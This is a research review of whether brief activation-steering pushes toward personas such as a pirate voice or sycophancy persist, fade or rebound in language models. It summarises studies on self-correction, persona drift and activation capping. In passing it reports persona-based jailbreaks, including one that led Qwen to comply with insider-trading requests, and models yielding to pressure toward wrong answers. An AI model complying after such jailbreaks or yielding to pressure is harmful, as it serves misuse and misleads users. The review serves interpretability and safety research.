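Dialect should be the easiest trait to sustain, because the model keeps adding new evidence of the pirate persona as it writes. The three traits that Chen and colleagues focused on are all less visible than a dialect. For instance, plain instructions for descaling a kettle give the model no occasion to be sycophantic, so a push toward sycophancy might barely change them. The text would then contain nothing to sustain the trait after the push ends.

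The invented biography shows that persistence depends less on how often a trait appears than on whether the text at the release contains something that later text has to follow. A model might claim only once in a conversation to have been born in São Paulo, as Qwen did under continuous steering, but the sentence stays in the context and determines the answer to any later question about its birthplace. A slight preference for shorter sentences affects the whole answer but may not constrain later text in this way.

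Traits visible in the text might also lead the model to adopt traits that the text doesn't show. For example, the pirate opening of the kettle answer contains nothing about the law, but a model that has learned from stories about pirates may infer from the dialect that the speaker is lawless, and answer a later question about customs duties accordingly. This is more likely if Marks and colleagues are right that a model simulates whole characters.

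The *ContextEcho* results suggest that the effect is limited, since the transcripts changed the models' manner more than their account of who they were. A pushed model might therefore keep talking like a pirate while giving the Assistant's usual advice. Experimenters could then reach different conclusions about whether the persona had lasted, depending on whether they judged the tone or the advice.

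The formatting result in *One Token Can Be Enough* is the main evidence against this argument. A brief push still controlled the form of the last line after the reasoning, even though that form, like a choice of operator, is visible at only one point in the solution. So a trait that rarely shows can sometimes outlast the push.

The position of the push may explain the difference. Prefix Steering always includes the final token of the prompt, which also mattered a great deal in Loos and Eberle's cache swaps. The formatting directions also came from an explicit instruction, which the model must normally retain until the last line. A sycophancy push at the end of the prompt might still affect how the model responds to a user's poem several paragraphs later, while the same push in the middle of a paragraph about vinegar leaves nothing the model will use again.

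## When does the model return to its earlier persona, and does it overshoot?

The effect of a push can mostly disappear after the release, as Liu's switch from addition to multiplication did. A model can return to its earlier persona through *passive fading*, another name for washing out, or through *active correction*, in which it breaks off while the steering is still on, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and starts again. Neither is a rebound, which would take the model past its unsteered level. Researchers use "recovery" for both fading and correction, and some use "overshoot" for an effect across layers that involves no release.

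### Correction while the push is still on

Active correction is the best-documented kind of return, although the experiments steer topic rather than persona. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and used sparse-autoencoder features to steer them towards an unrelated subject at every token of the answer. They set the strength for each feature so that a model's first attempt at the question scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model then split each answer wherever the model explicitly started over, and scored every attempt.

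In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they amplified a feature for body positions. The model began by listing standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which is from optics.

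The researchers call this Endogenous Steering Resistance, or ESR. An answer counts as ESR if the model restarts and its last attempt scores higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B met this standard in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers. It restarted in 7.4%, so about half of the restarts helped. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models all stayed below 1%. The study can't establish whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. No model restarted in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering must be responsible. Directions taken from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse-autoencoder features.

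Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track after any digression raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. The ESR rate rose almost in proportion, from 3.8% to 14.8%, so each restart was no more likely to help. Training Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also led to more restarts without improving their success rate.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to the restarts. They found 26 whose activity differed between answers paired with their own questions and answers shuffled among the questions. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the ESR rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not lower either rate. Each condition had nearly 5,000 answers, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

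It is less clear what these features do. The researchers first called them "off-topic detectors" but dropped the name after reviewers' comments, because roughly half are more active when the text is on topic. On 20 new questions, zeroing them lowered the ESR rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a drop of only three answers, from 12 to 9. In the main experiment, three quarters of the restarts still occurred after the ablation, so the features can only be part of the cause.

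### What triggers a restart, and what comes after it

The model could be restarting in response to an internal signal of the disturbance or to the off-topic words already in its answer. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to the unsteered model as the beginning of its own answer. In the two-by-two test, this is the condition with pushed text and clean states.

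| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off, 500 characters of off-topic text | 7.0% | About 95% |
| Steering off, 1,100 to 2,000 characters | 11.3% to 13.5% | About 95% |
| Steering on throughout, same questions | 2% to 3% | About 50% |

(The last row is lower than 7.4% because the researchers needed long off-topic openings, and this excluded questions on which the model had corrected itself early.)

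The text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less useful. This is the closest the study comes to a release test, and it shows that the same words that might lead the model to continue in kind can also lead it to reject them. An ordinary release would also leave the edited cache entries in place, and nobody has checked whether they change the restart rate.

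More than 85% of the unsteered continuations contained no explicit restart. They may have stayed on the wrong subject or returned to the right one without comment, and the judge was not designed to distinguish the two. The researchers also tried a second judge that looked for gradual returns. It gave its highest-scoring answers an average of 8.2 out of 10, while a human rater gave them 3.3. It had counted answers that never left the subject, and some in another language, as recoveries. A judge model used to track how a persona fades could make the same errors.

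The other control covers the text after the restart, when the model has to stay on topic despite continued steering. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 ESR episodes and scored three kinds of text, all written under steering. Answers with no helpful opening scored 8.7, continuations of a clean, on-topic opening scored 30.4, and text that followed the model's own restart scored 54.5. On-topic words in the context therefore account for roughly half of the improvement.

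The rest of the gap is unexplained. The model's own correction may be more effective context than a generic opening because it explicitly marks the previous subject as a mistake. The restart might also engage internal mechanisms, or the model might use the disturbance as information about what to suppress. Selection could also account for some of the gap, since the 447 episodes included only those whose last attempt beat their first, while the continuations of the clean opening weren't filtered this way. A fairer comparison would score every restart, including those that failed.

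The study offers little direct evidence about persona, and its design made persona steering unlikely. The researchers excluded abstract features because, in their experience, models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. They specifically told the filter to give low ratings to labels about conversational style. A pirate-style answer about descaling a kettle is also still on topic, so the model would need some cue other than the subject to correct it.

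### Can a model tell that its text is out of character?

A possible signal is the model's own uncertainty. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next word:

H = −Σ p · ln p

Entropy, H, is 0 nats when one token is certain and 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats when reading its own chat answers, compared with 1.74 on ordinary web text. Much of that difference comes from the chat format and the kind of text, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This reduction in entropy was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

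They then repeated the test with personas, having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write answers under one of eight personas and read them under the same one or a different one. Entropy was lowest when both personas were the default Assistant, slightly higher when both were the same other character, and higher still when they differed. This pattern was much weaker in the base model, so post-training must produce most of it.

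This supports the idea that a model could register out-of-character text, because its output probabilities already differ on such text. It doesn't show that the model would then return to character. Higher entropy spreads probability over more words, which raises the probability of plain English but also of any other alternative to the most likely next word, including a different kind of pirate talk.

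G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to the surprise of the latest token. They appended single tokens of varying probability to a fixed text and found that

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

where S is the surprise of the added token and ΔH the resulting change in entropy. A token more surprising than expected raises the entropy of the next prediction. The slope a was similar in all conditions, while β was clearly negative only in the chat format, where entropy fell even after a token of average surprise. Steering along a direction that tracks surprise changed the entropy as well, so the link is causal.

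A push could interfere with this signal. The steered model gave "Arr" a high probability during the push, so the word was not surprising then. If the model computes surprise from stored traces of its own predictions, the pirate words will look normal in an ordinary steered run and strange in a run with the same words but clean states. Restarts or plain sentences should then be more common with clean states. McKenzie and colleagues' figures fit this, but the steering was still on in their comparison, which alone could explain the difference.

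The signal also weakens as the model reads more persona text, because the text becomes less surprising. If uncertainty helps return the model to the Assistant persona, it should do so mainly in the first sentences.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it wrote a text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read one-sentence news summaries that it had written under different personas. In its default persona, it gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the summaries it wrote as a librarian, and 0.05 to those it wrote as a pirate. Low entropy can't fully explain these judgements, because the model also denied writing famous passages that it could predict almost word for word.

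Whether the model accepted the text as its own depended on its persona when reading it. Under a system prompt for the character in the text, it usually did, with an average probability of 0.78 across personas. So the model is more likely to accept pirate talk as its own when it is playing the pirate than when it is the Assistant. After steering stops, what happens may depend on which of these two personas the model is closer to when it reads back its last few sentences.

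G. and Lindsey studied another kind of recognition, in which the model reports whether someone else wrote the beginning of its answer. For example, they asked for an essay on any food and supplied the opening "Haggis is". When instructed in the system prompt to judge this, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had planted the opening. They then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's question with those from a question about haggis. The probability dropped below 0.01 in four of the five domains tested and to 0.16 in the fifth.

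The model therefore seems to store an intention while it reads the question and to compare the answer with it later. Replacing the cache entries worked even after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, so the comparison takes place when the model gives its verdict. The comparison also doesn't rely on the directions that track surprise.

A push in the middle of an answer would leave this record intact, because the model stored the entries for the question before the push began. In the kettle example, whatever the model stored about giving plain instructions would still be available after the push ended. But these tests concerned choice of subject, and a system prompt had asked the model to look for planted text. They show that the model can make such a comparison, but not that it does so unasked in the middle of an answer.

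### What the next request does to the persona

The conversation can restore a persona without any sign of recognition. Lu and colleagues studied which user messages move a model along their Assistant Axis, which measures closeness to the default character. They converted 15,000 messages from simulated conversations into vectors that summarise their meaning, then used the vectors to predict the next reply's position on the axis and how far it had moved since the previous reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in movement.

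The results suggest that each user message largely sets the persona's position anew. If messages instead shifted the persona from its previous position, they should have predicted the change well. A temporary push would therefore lose much of its effect when the user next writes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the simulated users were responding to the model. Their replies to a drifting model would carry information about the drift, so some of a message's apparent effect could be persistence.

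The researchers also sorted the messages by their effect:

| Replies stayed close to the Assistant | Replies moved away from it |
|---|---|
| Limited tasks, such as making a checklist | Demands that the model reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what an experience feels like |
| Editing and refinement | Requests for a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotional disclosures by a vulnerable user |

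The kettle question belongs on the left, so it is a hard test of persistence. The same pirate push would meet less resistance in the middle of a sea shanty or a conversation about machine consciousness. But the matched unsteered run would also be further from the Assistant, so there would be a smaller shift to measure.

In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, ordinary requests moved the model back toward the Assistant after a jailbreak. The first message told Qwen 3 32B to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model's projection started far from the Assistant. Asking about the broker's background moved it further away. Asking how a hobby trader should do research moved it back, and after several such questions it reached the Assistant's usual range. The model had complied with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused a request for a fake passport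 in half of the reruns, even though the jailbreak was still in the context. This is a single conversation, and although the projection returned to the usual range, the paper doesn't describe it moving beyond that range.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) found a much more persistent effect of earlier text. Its conversations pressed a model to accept a wrong answer, then told it to reset before giving its final answer. In five combinations of model and dataset with large effects, the average shift remaining after the reset instruction was 0.462. Deleting the turn with the strongest pressure reduced it to 0.408, and also deleting the medium-pressure turn reduced it to 0.278. It fell to about zero only when every turn containing pressure was deleted.

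These two results may differ because of the task. The pressure concerned the question the model had to answer at the end, while a criminal broker persona is irrelevant to advising a hobby trader. A pirate voice probably falls in between, since it is irrelevant to the vinegar but the model could plausibly use it to write the next sentence. In *ContextEcho*, a short reminder restored most of a model's usual manner, which suggests that manner is easier to reset than an answer the conversation has argued for.

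### Holding the persona in place from outside

Lu and colleagues also restored the Assistant deliberately, with *activation capping*, the technique that *Where is the Mind?* also used. The rule is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and τ is a floor. With a floor of 5, an activation with a projection of 2 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the method adds 3v and the projection becomes 5. An activation with a projection of 8 does not change.

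Capping worked best with the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their sample of Assistant and role-play answers, close to the Assistant's own average. They applied it at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, those jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. In a long conversation about machine consciousness, the uncapped Qwen encouraged a user's delusions, while the capped one hedged and suggested healthier behaviour.

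Capping shows that the model's position on the axis affects its behaviour, but it doesn't test whether a model would return by itself, because the experimenters apply the correction. Capping also can't produce overshoot on the axis where it acts, because it raises a projection only as far as the floor.

### How far and how fast the effect fades

We found only one experiment that steers a transformer away from its starting point, releases it and measures the return, and it uses music. In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) gave a small music-writing transformer the first 16 beats of a piece, steered the continuation towards different pitches or note lengths, and held it there. They then either set the steering to zero or actively steered the music back. The music recovered 36% to 62% of the way with steering set to zero, and 46% to 74% when steered back.

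The paper concludes that active steering drives the recovery. But recovery under passive release and back-steering never differed by more than 26 percentage points, so passive release must have achieved more than half as much as back-steering in every case. The effect of the original push faded, but not completely. A recovery above 100% would have been an overshoot, and the averages were far below that. Each average covers only 20 pieces, though, so a few could have overshot while others hardly moved. Pitch also differs from persona in an important way, since a melody that has moved up an octave has no particular reason to come down again.

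*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) measured how long the emotion of a user's message stays detectable in a language model's hidden states. Zhang and Zhong gave Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B short emotional messages in the style of Reddit posts. They trained a probe to identify the message's emotion from the hidden state at a given point in the model's reply, and tested it from the first token of the reply to the 400th. Anger and fear stayed detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded much sooner. Disgust also faded quickly, even though the models represent it almost like anger.

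The researchers think this is because an assistant answers a cheerful message with a quick "glad to hear that" and moves on, but gives an angry or frightened one several soothing paragraphs. If they are right, the lasting trace of the user's anger is largely the assistant's calm response to it. Their probe could learn this pattern because it received the position in the reply as an input and was trained on examples from the whole reply. High accuracy at token 300 therefore means that the reply still depends on the user's emotion, not that the model's tone still expresses it.

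A probe trained to tell pushed runs from unsteered ones can't distinguish persistence from rebound. Suppose pushing a model toward a pirate persona always left it unusually formal 200 tokens later. A probe trained at that distance would do very well, and someone might take its accuracy as proof that the pirate persona had persisted. A projection onto a fixed persona direction avoids this problem because its sign shows which way the activation has moved.

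This experiment also used no steering, and the user's message stayed in the context. Still, it suggests that persona directions will fade at different rates, depending on how much each one gives the model to continue in its reply.

### Has anyone measured a rebound?

A search of recent preprints found no measurement of a rebound after the push ends, for persona or any other property of text. The returns described above all stopped at the ordinary level or short of it. The search was not exhaustive, and few experiments could have detected a rebound.

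The word "overshoot" does appear in work on steering with feedback controllers, which adjust the strength according to the remaining error. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), e(k) is the difference between the desired and the actual activation at layer k, and an overshoot occurs when

⟨e(k), e(0)⟩ < 0

so that the error at a later layer points the opposite way from the error at the start. It happens because the controller adds up past errors and keeps pushing after it has reached the target. This takes place across the layers during steering, and the controller causes it. Prokopiou and colleagues report a similar brief overshoot in the strength of their steering. Neither result concerns what a model does when left alone.

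The simple Bayesian account with two speakers rules out a rebound, but one could still happen if a model that counteracts a push while it is on keeps counteracting it afterwards. Suppose the pirate projection is 1 without steering, the push adds 6, and the model's resistance subtracts 2, so the projection during the push is 5. If the resistance continues even briefly after the push ends, the projection falls to −1, which is 2 below the unsteered run. These numbers are invented, but many after-effects arise this way in systems that adapt to a constant disturbance.

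McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model may suppress the steering direction during ESR, as one possible explanation for the unexplained half of the improvement. The features they linked to self-correction were also still about twice as active after a restart as in answers that never went wrong. Switching the steering off just after the model writes "wait, that's not right" would test this explanation. The projection onto the steering direction should then dip below that of an unsteered answer if the model was suppressing it, or settle at the unsteered level if the corrected text accounted for all of the improvement.

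### What would count as a rebound

To show that the model overshoots after a push in the positive direction, an experimenter would have to find that the shift Δ(t) is negative, by more than chance would explain, in a window chosen beforehand.

The measure must also be able to fall below its ordinary level. The plain kettle answer would score 0 out of 100 for pirate talk, so a judge using that scale could never record a rebound, however stiff the pushed answer became. A scale from very casual to very formal could record it. The projection has no lower limit, but given the steering result in *ContextEcho*, a dip should count as a rebound only if the writing changes too.

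Pushing in the opposite direction is a useful further check for overshoot. If the model overshoots after a push towards the pirate persona and becomes too formal, an equal push away from it should leave the model too casual. If both pushes leave it too formal, the model is probably reacting to being disturbed, as it might after a random push.

An experimenter has to measure formality in every run, not only in those where the model apologised for the pirate talk. The runs with an apology are the most likely to show a rebound, and averaging only those leaves out the runs in which the model still says "ye landlubber". Even an average over every run can hide a rebound in a third of them if the pirate persona persists in the rest.

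Finally, a rebound is probably small, so detecting one takes many prompts. If the shift is −0.8, as in the invented kettle example, and the difference between pushed and unsteered runs has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, an experimenter would need about 110 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% level. With 12 prompts, the number Liu used for the Chinese openings, the standard error would be about 0.9, and a rebound of that size would look the same as complete fading.

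## How do the strength, length and timing of the push change the outcome?

Most experiments on temporary pushes keep constant the strength of the vector, the number of tokens it covers and where it starts. Any of these could determine whether a persona fades or lasts. The evidence on their effects comes from continuous steering, from steering of scattered tokens, and from single edits aimed at refusal, emotion or reasoning. One large study did steer personas, but it never stopped steering partway through an answer.

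### Stronger steering works only up to a point

That study is *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* by Bas and Novak (2025). They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including talking like a pirate, extraversion, manipulation, double spacing and imitating Marie Curie. They built each direction with Chen and colleagues' method and added it at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then rated each answer's trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question.

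Trait scores rose at small steering coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and came close to zero at the largest coefficients. A few traits, mostly related to formatting, gained from stronger steering.

The most effective steering strength also varies. For a vegan persona, directions built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while directions built from more examples tolerated stronger steering. The distance between the trait-showing and trait-suppressing examples didn't predict how well a direction worked (the correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.045). So experimenters can't infer the right strength from the vector and have to measure it for each persona.

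Two tests gave conflicting rankings of which kinds of persona respond best to steering, so neither ranking deserves much weight. In the test of coefficients, archetypes such as the pirate reached some of the highest peaks. In a separate comparison with prompting, steering averaged 67.1 out of 100 for archetypes and 90.8 for personality traits.

If a persona lasts mainly through the text written during the push, the strength with the most lasting effect should be near the top of the inverted U, where the model writes the most recognisable pirate talk. Beyond that strength, the text contains less pirate talk and more nonsense. A 20-token push might work at a higher coefficient than continuous steering does, because garbled words have less time to accumulate, but this is a guess.

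### Basins, and why there might be a threshold

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, give a reason to think that small pushes fade while larger ones take hold. A basin here is a region of activation space where the layers squeeze neighbouring activations closer together. To find basins, the researchers took an activation x and rotated it towards another direction u without changing its length:

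x(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ · cos θ + u · sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1. They passed the points on this circle through several layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle θ changed. The output moves slowly within a basin and quickly at a barrier, where the layers move neighbouring activations further apart.

Activations from real text lay in basins, and a circle through two such activations usually crossed a barrier between them. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin. As the artificial activations passed through more layers, they behaved more like natural ones, which the researchers interpret as error correction.

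As an invented example, suppose the nearest barrier is 30° away and the steering vector is at right angles to the activation. Adding a vector 0.3 times as long as the activation turns the activation by 17°, and the later layers pull it back. A vector 0.8 times as long turns it by 39°, past the barrier, and the same layers pull it into the new basin. The outcome would then change almost all at once when the vector became long enough to cross the barrier.

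Finlayson and colleagues tested the effect of steering strength by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the most probable next token was Chinese in 58.6% of cases with the plain steering vector and in 74.8% with the best fixed strength. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, raised this to 77.9%. The best possible strength for each token would have given 82.4%. The gain over the best fixed strength is small but in the direction the theory predicts, since a fixed vector will fall short for some tokens and overshoot for others.

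However, the test measures only the next token. The crossing happens over layers at a single position, so the test doesn't show whether the model is still across the barrier fifty words later. The only evidence over time is one illustrated example, in which the researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token position of the answer into a "refusal" basin. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin too.

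But those later tokens were the words of a refusal, and the activations of ordinary refusals lie in the same place without steering. The text alone could explain the whole pattern, as Chinese text did in Liu's experiment. Even across layers, it is unclear how strongly a basin keeps an activation in place. The effect disappeared when Shih and colleagues subtracted their vector a few layers after adding it. This seems to count against basins, but subtracting a vector of that size could also carry the activation back over the barrier.

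So basins may explain why a weak push fails to change the next word. They don't yet explain why a persona would stay.

### Can a stronger push make up for a shorter one?

*One Token Can Be Enough* includes a formula for exchanging length for strength. Compare two ways of steering with the same vector r. One adds λr to every token in a set S, and the other adds βr to a single token j from that set. A later token attends to the steered tokens with weights a_i. The two methods contribute the same amount of the vector to its attention output when

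β* = λ · Σa_i / a_j

where the sum runs over all the tokens in S. Let λ be 0.1, and let the later token give a weight of 0.30 to the steered tokens together, of which 0.10 goes to token j. Steering them all contributes 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 of the vector. A single token with a weight of 0.10 has to carry three times the strength to contribute the same 0.03:

β* = 0.1 × 0.30 / 0.10 = 0.3

Steering one token gives exactly the same attention output as steering many only if the vector doesn't change the attention weights. Otherwise, the upper limit on the error grows with how much the vector changes the match between the later token's query and the steered keys. In OLMo 3 7B, the researchers compared steering 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1 with steering one token at various strengths. Over 100 harmful requests, the predicted strength gave the closest attention output of the single-token strengths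 they tried.

Matching the attention output may not match the behaviour. The required strength also depends on the later token's attention weights, which differ between tokens, so no single value can be right for a whole answer. If another later token also puts a weight of 0.30 on the steered tokens but only 0.02 on token j, the formula gives a strength of 1.5 instead of 0.3.

Unlike a single edit, continuous steering acts directly on the prediction at each steered token, so it keeps changing the words, which then change everything after them. The formula holds all of this fixed. Even where the formula succeeds, a perfect imitation of continuous steering could bring the same loss of ability.

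The formula can also give absurdly high strengths for long pushes. If all 128 tokens received equal attention, one token would need a strength of 12.8, nearly thirteen times the typical length of an activation. Rescaling before the next attention step, which the proof leaves out, would then shrink the token's original content to about 8% of its usual length. For their behavioural tests, the researchers chose strengths based on results instead of using β*, and found that a stronger vector only partly compensated for a shorter push.

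### Steering some of the tokens

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested how many tokens need the vector. Their method adds the vector at each token with probability p. They used it to make Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B less toxic, more fearful or sadder in continuations of up to 128 tokens. In Llama, steering a random half of the tokens gave over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. Fear and sadness needed more steered tokens, and passed 75% of the full effect by p = 0.7.

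On the fear task, the best strength was the one that added the most fear while the text stayed fluent. It tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell. The formula for β* also predicts a rise. If every token gets equal attention, halving the number of steered tokens should double the best strength. The experiment supports the predicted rise but doesn't test how large it should be.

Random steering never really stops, so it isn't a push. At p = 0.5, the chance that the next ten tokens all go unsteered is about 0.1%. But the researchers also tried something much closer to a push, in which they steered only the first 32 or 64 tokens. (They call this a prompt window, but the share of generated tokens they count as steered fits a window at the start of the continuation.) The table gives results for Gemma:

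| Tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|
| First 32, in about 90% of runs | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64, in about 90% of runs | 0.232 | 0.135 |
| A random 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| A random 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

The figures are changes in a classifier's probability, with standard deviations of about 0.02 to 0.03. For toxicity, steering the first 32 tokens produced most of the effect, and steering the next 32 added nothing. For fear, doubling the window roughly doubled the effect, to about half that of near-continuous steering.

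A likely explanation is that the two tasks leave the model with different text to continue. A continuation that starts out non-toxic is unlikely to become toxic later. A fearful opening departs from what a neutral prompt implies, so the model may gradually return to the neutral subject once the vector is removed. The classifier also scored the steered words, so the extra fear could even be confined to them.

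Explaining how to descale a kettle in a pirate's voice is also a departure from the model's usual style. If steering toward a persona works like steering toward fear, the length of the push will matter a great deal, but if it works like steering toward toxicity, a few dozen tokens will be enough. I expect something in between, because a dialect probably gives the model more to continue than fear does.

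### Steering the tokens that need it

A random choice of tokens wastes some of the steering on words that already show the trait. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues instead spent a fixed budget of steered tokens where the projection was low. One of their methods steers the tokens with the lowest projections. The other, CLABS, also keeps a running average of the shortfall over roughly the last five tokens, so that a long lapse attracts more steering than a brief dip:

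probability of steering = p₀ + 1.0 × (current shortfall) + 0.2 × (average recent shortfall)

Here p₀ is a constant that keeps the method within its budget, and the probability stays between 0 and 1. With p₀ = 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.5 that has lasted a while, the probability is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the same shortfall has only just appeared, the last term is smaller.

When the fewest tokens were steered, the two methods changed the text two to three times as much as random steering of the same number of tokens. The difference shrank as more tokens were steered. Most of the benefit came from looking at the current token. In a toxicity test with half the tokens steered, random steering reduced the score by 0.12, steering by the current shortfall alone reduced it by 0.21, and adding the running average reduced it by 0.24. The extra 0.03 from the running average is about as large as the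 uncertainty.

The same amount of steering has a larger effect where the text lacks the trait. A push toward a pirate persona, for example, may do more during a plain stretch of the answer than an equal push when the model is already talking like a pirate. But the models tested were base models, which had no chat training to give them a default Assistant persona.

The paper also contains an equation for what happens after a push, although its purpose there is to prove that CLABS is stable. It assumes that the projection carries over from one token to the next by a constant factor φ, between 0 and 1, and that steering a token raises the next projection by g. Subtracting an unsteered run leaves

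Δ(t+1) = φ · Δ(t) + g · m(t)

where m(t) is 1 for a steered token and 0 for any other. After k steered tokens the shift is g · (1 − φ^k) / (1 − φ), and after the release it shrinks by the factor φ at every token. With invented values of φ = 0.9 and g = 0.5:

| Length of push | Shift at release | Shift 20 tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 3.3 | 0.40 |
| 20 tokens | 4.4 | 0.53 |
| 60 tokens | 5.0 | 0.61 |

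In this equation, a longer push soon stops helping. Going from 20 tokens to 60 adds only 0.08. In the Bayesian account, the same change crossed the 40-token threshold and turned a fading persona into a lasting one. Varying the length of a push is therefore a good way to tell the two accounts apart.

The equation assumes that pushes fade, so it isn't evidence that they do. It keeps φ below 1, which rules out lock-in, and never negative, which rules out rebound. The value of φ is also an assumption, and the constant rate of decay fits poorly with the power laws that Luo et al. and Xiang measured.

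Eshraghi and colleagues added the vector at layer 16 and read the projection at the same layer, before adding anything to the current token. The altered cache can't affect a reading at that layer, so any carryover must come through the text, and a φ measured this way would describe only that route. The same problem probably affected Morise's next-token reading.

### One edit at the start of an answer

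The clearest evidence on timing comes from reasoning. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features that are more active when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. They then gave models a prompt that asked for a direct answer and amplified one such feature at the first generation step only. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the percentage of correct answers rose sharply:

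| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, one edit | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

A single edit lengthened Llama 3.1 8B's answers from an average of 17 tokens to 83, adding several sentences of reasoning. The edit added little when the prompt already asked for reasoning.

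In the two Llama models, the feature's activation peaked early in the answer and then fell quickly, while the model was still reasoning. He and colleagues take this as support for intervening early. It also shows that the projection onto a direction that marks the start of a behaviour can fall while the behaviour continues, so a fall in the pirate projection would not prove that the model had stopped acting like a pirate.

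The main comparison is between an edit at the first step and no edit, so it doesn't show how much less effective a later edit would be. A later edit could be much less effective in this task because a model told to answer directly writes the number almost at once, and after that there is nothing left to reason about. This limit is specific to the task and doesn't apply to a persona, which the model can express at any point in its response.

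The kind of direction may also matter. Steering with a difference of means, the usual way to build persona directions, raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 8.4% to 16.2%, while steering with the single feature raised it to 74.0%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for the two methods were much closer, at 68.4% and 73.3%.

### Steering the prompt or the answer

An experiment on autonomy compared steering the prompt with steering the generated text in a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The outcome was how much the model asked the user questions instead of getting on with the task. Steering only the prompt reduced this by 0.64 standard deviations (d = −0.64). Steering only the generated tokens at the same strength gave d = −0.20, which was too small to count as an effect.

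Autonomy is a disposition, so it is closer to persona than maths is. The result suggests that the model's behaviour was largely set by the time it began to write. If this holds generally, a push in the middle of an answer comes too late to change that behaviour much.

There are two good reasons not to draw that strong a conclusion. This model, like Qwen3.5-4B, has a recurrent state. Steering the whole prompt changes that state repeatedly before the answer begins, and an ordinary transformer may respond differently. Also, whether to ask the user is a single decision, probably an early one, whereas speaking like a pirate involves word choices in every sentence.

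The measured effect was −0.20, not zero, and an experimenter needs about 390 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. One null result in one model doesn't show that mid-text pushes fail, and Vitenko's mid-text push, made at a paragraph break, succeeded.

### Where to place a persona push

**The first token of the answer** is the time to push with the most evidence behind it. Brief steering there has changed refusals, politeness, the format of a final line and the use of reasoning, although nobody has tested it on a persona far from the Assistant. In the kettle answer, the model has not yet written any plain sentences that could counteract the push, and if the push produces "Arr", every later word follows from a pirate's opening. The push has to be strong enough to change the first word or one soon after it. The results for fear suggest that one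 token may not be enough, and that the push should cover the first sentence or two.

**Mid-sentence** is the least promising place for a push. This is untested because random steering, though it often lands mid-sentence, never stops for long. After "Fill the kettle with equal parts water and", almost any speaker would say "vinegar". A push over two or three such tokens may not change a single word, leaving only the altered cache entries, which had almost no effect in Vitenko's replay. A longer push would reach the start of the next sentence, where the model has more choice, and would probably have most of its effect there.

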